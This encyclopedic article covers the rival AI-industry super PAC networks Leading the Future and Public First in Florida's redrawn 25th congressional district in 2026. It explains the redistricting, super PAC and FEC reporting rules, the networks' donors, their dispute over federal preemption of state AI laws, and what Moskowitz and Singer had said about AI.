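# Rival AI super PACs in Florida's 25th congressional district, 2026

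## The redrawn district and the rules for outside money

Florida's 25th congressional district runs along the Atlantic coast between Delray Beach and Miami Beach. In 2026, two political networks with money from the AI industry backed opposing candidates there. Leading the Future, which favors light, national rules for AI, spent about $310,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, spent about $1.6 million to help the Republican, Scott Singer, with nearly half going to attacks on one of his primary rivals. The race drew notice because both men won their primaries, which set the networks' candidates against each other. Moskowitz won the general election in November.

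### The new map

States usually redraw their House districts once a decade, after the census, but Florida redrew its map again in 2026. The news service The Center Square counted it among ten states that had redrawn their maps within about a year to help one party. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, submitted a map on 27 April, which the Florida Senate (2026) circulated to its members. Both chambers passed it two days later, and DeSantis signed it on 4 May.

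Under the old map, Florida elected twenty Republicans and eight Democrats to the House. Inside Elections' *Florida House* (2026) calculated that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, would have led in four districts instead of eight in the 2024 presidential election under the new lines. Two techniques account for most of the change. Around Tampa, the new lines spread Democratic voters across four districts, each of which Donald Trump had carried by 10 to 20 points ("cracking"). In South Florida, they concentrate Democrats in three very safe seats, around West Palm Beach, Fort Lauderdale and Miami ("packing"), which leaves fewer Democrats for the districts in between, including the new 25th. Inside Elections described the 25th as having "no true predecessor", because the mapmakers assembled it from areas they had not needed for the three safe seats.

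Four Democratic-held seats were at risk: the 9th, south of Orlando; the 14th, in Tampa; and the 22nd and 25th, in South Florida. The district numbers are a poor guide to which politicians were in trouble, because several incumbents switched districts. Moskowitz had represented the 23rd. The new 23rd was a safe Democratic seat about 20 miles further north, and four-fifths of its residents came from the old 22nd, so the 22nd's representative, Lois Frankel, ran there. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who held the old 25th, ran in the 20th. That left the new 25th for Moskowitz. WLRN's *Congressman Moskowitz pivots to FL-25 seat after DeSantis shuffles redistricting map* (2026) reported his change of plan in the week of the signing. In an analysis carried by ArcaMax, Dave Wasserman of the Cook Political Report, a forecasting newsletter, included Moskowitz but not Frankel among the members whom the plan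 "seriously endangers".

For a few weeks it was unclear whether the district would exist. Florida's constitution has barred partisan line-drawing since voters approved the Fair Districts Amendment in 2010, and voting-rights groups sued within a day after the new map was signed. DeSantis's team argued that the amendment conflicted with a decision it expected from the US Supreme Court, and the court later issued that decision. Moskowitz formally entered the race on 28 May, one day after a state court upheld the map, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jared Moskowitz launches bid in competitive Florida district* (2026). The Florida Supreme Court declined to intervene on 10 June. The deadline for candidates passed on 12 June, ten weeks before the primary, according to the Miami Herald's *South Florida's scrambled congressional races are locked in. Here's what to know* (2026).

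### Who lives there and how they vote

The new district drew 46 percent of its residents from the old 23rd, 30 percent from the old 24th and only 16 percent from the old 25th, so Moskowitz already represented nearly half of them. It covers parts of Palm Beach, Broward and Miami-Dade counties. Its residents are more likely than those of the old 25th to be white (54 percent against 31) and to hold a college degree (49 percent against 42). The *2026 Florida Congressional Primary Preview* (2026) from MCI Maps, a site that analyzes Florida elections, puts the Jewish share of the population at about 25 percent, the highest of any district in the state. Registered voters are 35.9 percent independent, 32.9 percent Republican and 31.2 percent Democratic, according to *Rep. Jared Moskowitz Announce Reelection Bid in Florida's 25th Congressional District* (Manjarres, 2026).

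Trump beat Harris by 54.2 to 45.0 percent within the new lines in 2024, according to a calculation by the election site The Downballot that Ballotpedia's *Moskowitz, Singer compete in Florida's redrawn 25th Congressional District* (2026) cites. Four years earlier Joe Biden had carried the same territory by about 5 points. MCI Maps attributes the swing, some 14 points in all, largely to Hispanic and Jewish voters. (Inside Elections gives Biden a 9-point win and Trump a 5-point one, which looks like the same two margins swapped.)

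This history explains why descriptions of the district differ. In *Democrat Rep. Jared Moskowitz wins newly created 25th district*, Gillespie (2026) reported for the public radio station WLRN that observers had expected it to favor Republicans, as the 2024 results alone would suggest. Forecasters including Cook and Inside Elections rated it a toss-up. The district was exactly even on Inside Elections' Baseline measure, which averages party performance over past elections. The toss-up rating seems the better summary, since the 9-point margin came from one very good Republican year and the Democrats had a sitting congressman to run.

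The effect of any one group's money is hard to isolate in a seat this close. Republicans held the House by 219 seats to 212, with four vacancies, and the Miami Herald reported in June that fundraising groups from both national parties planned to spend heavily in the district.

### The candidates

The primaries took place on 18 August and the general election on 3 November. Two Democrats and five Republicans competed for their parties' nominations. The sums below come from MCI Maps' preview, published shortly before the primaries, and exclude spending by outside groups.

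| Candidate | Primary | Background | Raised | Lent to own campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Moskowitz | Democratic | Congressman since the 2022 election; earlier Florida's emergency management director under DeSantis | $2.9 million | none listed |
| Oliver Larkin | Democratic | Labor organizer and democratic socialist | $700,000 | none listed |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Mayor of Boca Raton from 2018 to 2026 | $1.5 million | $700,000 |
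| Dan Franzese | Republican | Businessman who ran for Congress against Frankel in 2022 and 2024 | $200,000 | $1.3 million |
| George Moraitis | Republican | Navy veteran and former state representative | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Joe Kaufman | Republican | Frequent candidate who lost to Moskowitz in 2024 | $600,000 | none listed |
| Raven Harrison | Republican | Earlier ran for Congress in Texas | $250,000 | $500,000 |

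Singer and Moraitis had both been campaigning to unseat Moskowitz in the old 23rd district. After the legislature passed the map, they switched to the 25th within a day of each other (Bakich, 2026, *George Moraitis Announces 25th Congressional District Run*). After the primaries, Peter Jassenoff, a Libertarian, and Michaelangelo Hamilton, a write-in candidate, joined Moskowitz and Singer in the general election.

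### What a super PAC may do

That table does not include the AI networks' money because the networks spent it through super PACs rather than through campaigns. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

This arrangement grew out of a series of court decisions, which the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) describes. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what people spend on elections independently of a candidate. It reasoned that an ad made without coordinating with the candidate is worth less to that candidate, and so is a poor way to buy a favor. In 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* extended the same freedom to companies and labor unions. A federal appeals court then held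 in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither do donations to groups that only spend independently, and it struck down the limits on those donations. These rulings are constitutional doctrine, and a member of Congress may still feel grateful to a group that spent heavily to help.

A super PAC can accept contributions of any size from people, companies, unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. It must register with and report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that publishes campaign finance reports. An ordinary PAC, unlike a super PAC, may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, but it may accept no more than $5,000 a year from any one individual. Candidates may help a super PAC raise money, but they may ask an individual donor for no more than $5,000 a year.

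A super PAC spends its money on independent expenditures. Under the FEC's instructions for its reporting form (2016), an independent expenditure must fund a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate. The spender must not have produced the message in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, a party or their agents, or at their request or suggestion.

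The second condition is that super PACs may not coordinate their spending with campaigns. If a super PAC plans an ad with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution to that campaign, and super PACs may not contribute to campaigns. On every report of an independent expenditure, the super PAC's treasurer certifies under penalty of perjury that the spending was not coordinated.

On 30 June, while this race was under way, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, the decision does not affect existing restrictions on other coordinated spending, so super PACs are still barred from coordinating their spending with candidates.

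Throughout the race the FEC lacked a quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to conduct official business, so the commissioners could not meet to examine possible violations. Committees still filed reports, which the public could read. The FEC was down to two members in October, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). By 2 December it had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest gap in half a century, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), which quoted the *New York Times*.

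### Donors without names

A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor can be an organization, often a 501(c)(4) group, a type of nonprofit named for a section of the tax code. These groups may spend on politics and generally do not have to name their own donors, which is why critics call such funding "dark money".

A person or company can give to a nonprofit, which can then give any amount to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as the contributor, so the original source of the money "is not necessarily disclosed", as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* puts it. In the Florida race, the Public First network includes a nonprofit of this kind, Public First Action, alongside Defending Our Values, the super PAC that backed Singer. FEC records are therefore strong evidence of what Defending Our Values spent and on whom, but much weaker evidence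 of who originally provided the money.

### When the reports are due

Super PACs file regular reports covering all their income and spending. Voters would often see those reports too late, so super PACs must also report independent expenditures on a faster schedule, which the FEC's *Independent expenditures* explains.

- **48-hour reports.** Up to and including the 20th day before an election, a committee has to report once its independent expenditures on that election reach $10,000. The report is due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day after the ad reaches the public. Each further $10,000 requires another report.
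- **24-hour reports.** After that, until 24 hours before election day, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the report is due by 11:59 p.m. on the following day.

According to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*, 24-hour reports replaced 48-hour reports for spending on Florida's August primary from 30 July to 16 August. For the 3 November election, the 24-hour period ran from 15 October to 1 November.

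The time limit for reporting an ad starts when the public sees it, which may be well after the committee ordered it. The spending thresholds apply to a contest as a whole, so a committee adds what it spends for one candidate to what it spends against that candidate's opponent, but it counts the primary and the general election separately. If a committee does not yet know what an ad cost, it reports an estimate and gives the actual cost in its next regular report, so totals from the fast reports can differ slightly from the final ones.

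### Reading one line of a report

Defending Our Values PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 24 July, is a good example because it has only one entry. It lists a payment of $23,873.40 to Cattle Gap Communications of Tallahassee, dated 22 July, 27 days before the primary. The committee gave the purpose as "Mailers" and listed the candidate as Scott M. Singer and the office as the House seat for Florida's 25th district. The form also has boxes to show whether spending supports or opposes the candidate. Defending Our Values was backing Singer, so this money counts as support.

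The 48-hour rule applied at that date, and the sum was well over the $10,000 threshold. Spending on mailers that went out on 22 July had to be reported by 11:59 p.m. on 24 July. The page is time-stamped 10:49 that evening.

The entry gives the exact amount spent, $23,873.40, but describes the material only as "mailers." They could be about AI, taxes or Singer's record as mayor, and a reader would need a copy to find out. The payee is a vendor, so the entry doesn't show who designed or printed them. It also doesn't identify the donors who funded them. Their names, or the name of the nonprofit they gave through, would be in the committee's regular reports.

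Readers are most likely to misread the last field, which holds a running total for the calendar year. On 24 July that total was also $23,873.40, because this was the committee's first reported spending on the contest. Three days later, Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reported two more payments to Cattle Gap for mailers, each of $4,390.20, one listed under Singer and the other under Dan Franzese. The identical sums on the same day suggest a single mailing that praised one man and attacked the other, with the cost split evenly, though the form does not confirm it. The running total rose to $28,263.60 after the first payment and $32,653.80 after the second. It covers all the committee's spending on the primary, for and against, so it is higher than the amount spent on Singer, which was $28,263.60 by then. That amount can be found only by adding up the lines that carry Singer's name.

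## How two opposed AI political networks formed, August 2025 to July 2026

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, supported the ban, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Leading the Future launched in August, and Public First launched in November to oppose it.

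### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began with more than $100 million in commitments and two leaders from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Josh Vlasto is a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a cryptocurrency skeptic.

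In its launch statement, published in Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Leading the Future pledged to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as the people who support those policies. It said it would work first in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that the launch would probably not have happened if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, in 2021 after disagreements about safety.

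Four people supplied almost all of the roughly $75 million that the lead committee raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tallies industry spending on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted that the Brockmans say they gave in a personal capacity and that OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. News reports nonetheless often call the network OpenAI's.

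Leading the Future passes its money to two other super PACs, which buy the ads. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, so a committee can support a Democrat without also spending on Republicans. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that each had received $5 million from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. Each received another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and $10 million in the second, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That brought the total to $20 million each, and Leading the Future still had $31.5 million on 30 June. The $310,000 that Think Big spent on Moskowitz was about 1.5 percent of what it had received by then.

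The network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its three super PACs had reported about $51 million from outside donors to the FEC. The larger figure includes money raised by affiliated nonprofits. One of them, Build American AI, started a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for "a uniform national approach to AI", Gizmodo reported. Some of the difference may also be pledges, but FEC records don't show how much.

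### Public First

Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, announced Public First in response to the industry's $100 million, according to a news roundup from the Institute for Family Studies. Their Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, registered with the FEC on 25 November 2025, according to Citation Needed. In the launch press release, quoted in danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Stewart called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". Carson spoke of risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity.

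Stewart leads Defending Our Values, and Carson leads its Democratic counterpart, Jobs and Democracy. A third super PAC, Public First, collects money and passes it to the other two. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, sits above all three.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy and that most of the political money so far had gone to groups opposing regulation. Public First Action could not use the gift to influence federal elections, although many news outlets assumed it would fund campaign ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions from federal contractors. An Anthropic spokesperson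 replied that the company had restricted the money from the start. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on 21 July, it said that neither gift could go toward electing any candidate for federal, state or local office.

Anthropic's employees were free to give their own money for election ads, and several did. The table lists the largest gifts from individuals to each network's lead super PAC, according to Citation Needed and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

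| Donor | Employer or role | Lead super PAC | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | Wife of Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
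| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Public First | $1 million | May 2026 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | Public First | $999,900 | June 2026 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | Public First | $500,000 | June 2026 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | Public First | $500,000 | By April 2026 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | Public First | $400,000 | June 2026 |

Very little of the Anthropic employees' money went to the Republican side. The Public First super PAC raised $3.4 million between April and June, mostly from those employees, and transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm.

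### Where Defending Our Values got its money

Defending Our Values, the committee that later supported Singer in Florida, had raised $8.41 million by 30 September 2026. About 94 percent of that came from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Another $300,000 came through the Public First super PAC. Anthropic employees gave the committee $105,000 directly, nearly all of it from Leike.

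Defending Our Values PAC reported $5.3 million in receipts for the year up to 3 June. On 30 June it had about $315,000 in the bank, yet it spent about $1.6 million in Florida's 25th district from late July. Most of the Florida money must therefore have reached it after 30 June, and nearly all of that came from Public First Action. It is not known who gave the money to Public First Action.

The records show that Anthropic is the largest known donor to the nonprofit and that its employees are the largest known donors to the super PACs. The company's own $40 million could not be used for election ads. Some accounts, including Citation Needed's *Public First*, describe Anthropic as the main funder of the whole network, which the records do not show. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised over $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards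 group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that by then, which leaves about $60 million, mostly from people the group has not named.

Anthropic's money can still support election work indirectly, despite the restriction. A 501(c)(4) group may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. Every dollar that Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets Public First Action spend more of other donors' money on elections while staying under that limit. Transformer warned in April that the restriction could leave the network a "paper tiger". The network's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million by then. By late June, super PACs favoring AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and those favoring lighter rules had spent $22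 million, according to a Transformer count cited by Rogelberg.

Transformer also noted the irony that Public First Action, whose first policy aim is transparency from AI companies, had moved at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors into super PACs by April. Leading the Future's super PACs had named their donors. Cohen, the largest individual donor the Public First side had disclosed at the time, told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard".

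### What they disagree about

Both networks say they want a federal law on AI, so their dispute is narrower than their ads suggest. They differ on how strict the law should be and how much it should leave to the states.

Which state laws preemption would override depends on its wording. The ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have covered any state law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", according to the text quoted in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. Read literally, that wording includes rules on chatbots for children and software that screens job applicants, as well as safety rules for the most powerful models.

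On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a much narrower version, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws for three years, and only where they specifically regulate the development of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The laws most at risk were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, a bill that Illinois legislators had just passed. All three require developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

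The draft would have put similar duties into federal law. Large developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months, a stricter system than any of the three states had. But they would have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that the line between development and use is hard to draw. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but it might not if it also required changes to how a company trains the model.

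Leading the Future argues that a company cannot reasonably build one product under fifty sets of rules. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) that regulating state by state "in piecemeal fashion" makes the network's aims very difficult to achieve. The argument is strongest for laws on development. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, including people who had no vote there. President Trump made the same case in a December 2025 executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). According to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the order described a patchwork of state laws as a burden on companies and interstate commerce.

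Leading the Future's launch statement did not name a rule the network would accept in place of the state laws. The White House's proposal is probably the closest detailed guide, since the network's backers expected to be mostly in line with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress create no new federal AI regulator and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

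Carson of Public First, who is also president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded by calling the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake". He said states had been protecting people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. He argued that preemption would turn today's state protections from a floor into a ceiling, because states could no longer add rules when new harms appeared in a quickly changing field. This objection holds even if the federal rules are as good as the state ones when they pass, because it concerns laws that states have not written yet.

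Public First Action opposes only some forms of preemption. When Anthropic made its first gift, the priorities it listed included a "robust" federal framework and opposition to overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". The others were transparency about how companies manage the risks of their most advanced models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's own proposals go further. It wants developers of the riskiest models to test them, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation, and it wants the government to be able to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

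Both networks want national rules, support candidates in both parties, and present their position as the way to stay ahead of China. In February, Public First Action ran an ad praising Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, for a bill that would write Trump's call for a national framework into law, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group outside the network, warned in Fortune (2026) that Congress should not let the dispute over preemption block a federal law that the country needs. But each side doubts the other's good faith. Public First Action says that Leading the Future talks about a federal standard while privately fighting regulation of any kind.

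### The clash over Alex Bores

Before Florida, the networks' main direct fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary there in October 2025. Think Big paid for the campaign against him, while Jobs and Democracy defended him. One early ad against Bores argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

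The reported totals vary with the date and with which groups the reporter counted:

- On 19 February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) had $1.1 million against Bores and $450,000 for him.
- On 22 June, the day before the vote, Michigan Public had more than $15 million for both sides together.
- On 26 June, Rogelberg had $8 million against him and $19 million for him. The second figure includes other super PACs that favor AI safeguards as well as Public First's.
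- On 17 August, Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) had over $8 million from Leading the Future and over $15 million from Public First's network.
- Citation Needed's later running tally has $8.2 million against him and $13.2 million from Jobs and Democracy for him. It also gives $15.6 million as the network's spending for all Democrats, which may be where the August figure came from.

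By each of the last three counts, Bores's side spent over 50 percent more than Leading the Future. Bores still lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote.

Lasher had been the favorite, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, and he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so the result should not be counted as a win for Leading the Future. On election night he told both networks, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Kovacevich thought that both had been spending partly to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First wanted to show that such a person will have help.

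Attacks like the one on Bores were rare. In Citation Needed's tally, essentially all of the money Leading the Future spent opposing candidates was spent against him. The Public First network opposed only two candidates, both Republicans, and spent most of that money against Dan Franzese in Florida. The two networks usually spent money supporting candidates, mostly in different races. In Utah, for example, the Deseret News (2026) reported in June that Defending Our Values had spent about $880,000 supporting the Republican congresswoman Celeste Maloy in one district, while Think Big had spent $450,000 supporting the Democrat Ben McAdams in another.

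### Both networks back Byron Donalds

Both networks supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida's southwest coast, for governor. He had Trump's endorsement and a large lead in the polls for the 18 August primary. Leading the Future announced in February that it would spend $5 million on him, and by the end of March it had moved $3 million to a state committee called American Mission Florida. Public First Action started its own ads for him in mid-July. By 17 August each network had spent more than $2 million, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact published in Insurance Journal.

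Florida Governor Ron DeSantis is one of the few prominent Republicans to have pushed for stronger state regulation of AI. He backed an "AI Bill of Rights", which failed in the state legislature in 2026. His successor would have to decide whether to try again or follow Trump's preference for a light national standard.

Donalds had made statements that both networks could cite. In private conversations and questionnaire answers, he endorsed a light federal standard, which Leading the Future asks for. He also said, in private and in public, that states need to protect children from AI. Stewart took this as proof that Donalds was "unequivocal" about a role for the states. The two positions are compatible, at least until Congress passes a law that forces a choice between them.

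The ads did not show that the two groups opposed each other. In its advertising, Leading the Future's Republican super PAC told voters about Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI. Public First Action's ad praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI.

Both networks screen candidates for their views on AI. Public First Action sends them a questionnaire on transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules. Leading the Future says it looks for commitment to a national framework. But a politician who favors federal rules in general and state protections for children can satisfy both networks, and many politicians hold these views. The networks also tend to back likely winners. Kovacevich observed that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who seldom lose. Donalds was not an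 incumbent governor, but he was the clear favorite. Critics see this pattern as an attempt to buy access.

Besides Donalds, the two networks backed some of the same candidates in a few smaller races, including in Oklahoma and New Jersey. Support from one network is therefore weak evidence that a candidate rejects the other's position. The networks backed different candidates in the 25th district, but that alone does not establish that Moskowitz and Singer disagreed about AI.

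## What the candidates had said about AI before the money arrived

Before the summer of 2026, Moskowitz and Singer gave little public sign that they disagreed about AI or had thought much about it. Neither appears to have taken a clear position on preemption or on safety rules for AI developers, and the same is true of Dan Franzese and George Moraitis, two of Singer's rivals for the Republican nomination. Oliver Larkin, who challenged Moskowitz in the Democratic primary, said the most about technology companies, though his proposals dealt with personal data and social media.

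AI was already a political issue in Florida before the money arrived. The state had passed a law in 2024 requiring disclaimers on political ads that use AI deceptively, and a 2026 measure was meant to stop data centers from raising residents' utility bills, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026). A couple of Republicans running for governor accused Byron Donalds of being too friendly to data centers, and he responded with an ad promising conditions on building them. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026) described a split within the party over whether the state should write its own rules for data centers or defer to a lighter federal approach.

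### Jared Moskowitz

Moskowitz was the only one of the five in Congress, so he had the most chances to leave a record. The most relevant part of it is his May 2025 vote against the House budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which then contained the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

The vote is poor evidence of what Moskowitz thought about AI, although it went against the main aim of Leading the Future, the network that later supported him. The ban was one provision in a very large tax and spending bill that members had to vote on as a whole, so a Democrat who liked the ban could still have opposed the bill because of its tax cuts. Moskowitz does not appear to have given AI as a reason for his vote.

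His opponents did not treat it as a vote about AI either. On 23 May, the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the campaign arm of House Republicans, launched an ad against him over the vote. In the published script, the committee accused him of voting for a huge tax increase and for free benefits for illegal immigrants (NRCC, 2025). The ad can't establish his motives, but it does show which parts of the bill Republicans thought would hurt him.

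Others commented specifically on the ban. As the bill headed to the House floor, a group called NAIA sent members of Congress a statement that quoted the provision and pointed out its "huge exception" for rules imposed under federal law. The Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (2025), a committee of state legislators, wrote to the state's members of Congress "in strong opposition" to the ban. A similar comment from Moskowitz would have made his vote much easier to interpret.

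Preemption returned to the House several times over the next year:

- **September 2025.** A member introduced the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which combined a national framework with a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws. This is close to what Leading the Future asks for. The bill tracker on AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025*, from the American Institute of Physics, lists no co-sponsors from either party, so the absence of Moskowitz's name there reveals almost nothing about him in particular.
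- **November 2025.** House Republican leaders were considering whether to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.
- **June 2026.** Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of a federal AI law. It was a discussion draft, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted, so members did not have to vote on it.

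The June draft was probably the easiest of these for Moskowitz to comment on, because one of its two authors was a Democrat and Moskowitz presents himself as someone who works across party lines. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft or on the two earlier efforts.

On child safety, the nearest thing in his record is the CREEPER Act 2.0, a bill aimed at child-like sex robots that the House received in February 2025. LegiPlex's *Jared Moskowitz 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists him as a co-sponsor. Protecting children is a prominent theme in advertising by Public First, the network that opposed him, but I don't think his support for this bill shows that they agreed on AI. The bill concerns a physical product and doesn't address how to regulate chatbots or the companies that train AI models.

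Moskowitz had also written few bills in which he could have expressed a view on AI. Larkin, in the candidate survey published on Ballotpedia's *Oliver Larkin*, counted 11 between January 2023 and March 2025 and called none of them significant. Larkin was an opponent, and his count ends before most of the fight over preemption. When Moskowitz announced his campaign in the new district, he talked about the cost of living, political extremism and antisemitism. The statement Manjarres quoted did not mention AI.

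### Scott Singer

As mayor of Boca Raton, Singer talked about technology mainly as a source of jobs and better city services. In a newsletter column, *Mayor's Update* (2023), he mentioned a "BocaTech movement" and the city's investment in traffic-management technology. In Capital Analytics Associates' *Scott Singer, Mayor, City of Boca Raton* (2026), a January 2026 interview, he credited spending on infrastructure and public safety with attracting businesses. These remarks don't show how he thought Congress should regulate technology companies.

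Two themes in Singer's record come a little closer to the dispute between the networks, and they point in opposite directions. RJC PAC's *Scott Singer*, a biography from the Republican Jewish Coalition's political committee, praises him for cutting red tape and helping businesses overcome "burdensome and wasteful regulations". Leading the Future uses similar language about state AI laws. Singer also raised home rule, the power of cities to run their own affairs, when Florida's mayors elected him president of their association, according to the Boca Raton Tribune's *Boca Raton Mayor Named President of Florida League of Mayors*. Someone who defends cities against the state capital might also defend states against Washington, which is closer to Public First's position. But Singer was not talking about AI in either case, and plenty of politicians favor local control on some subjects and national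 rules on others.

Scott Singer entered the race for the old 23rd district in December 2025 with a message about taxes, costs, border security and national defense, according to Boca Post's *Boca Raton Mayor Scott Singer Launches Bid for Congress* (2025). On 15 July 2026, a week before the date of Defending Our Values' first reported payment for mailers, Scott Singer for Congress (2026) published a memo on what voters needed to know about him. The memo covers government waste and fraud, a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, lower taxes and the deportation of violent illegal immigrants, but does not mention AI.

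The memo also describes Singer as chairman of the Mayors' Council at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. His campaign cited the role only as proof that he had delivered on Trump's agenda, and the role does not show that he shares any position the institute has taken on AI. Loyalty to Trump does not indicate a candidate's position on AI either, since Donalds had Trump's endorsement and the support of both networks.

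Singer's public record contains no evident support for the policies Public First Action lists as priorities, such as transparency from AI developers or export controls on chips. Detailed answers to the network's questionnaire would be better evidence of his views than anything in his speeches as mayor. He may have told the network more in private, but voters could judge only what he had said in public.

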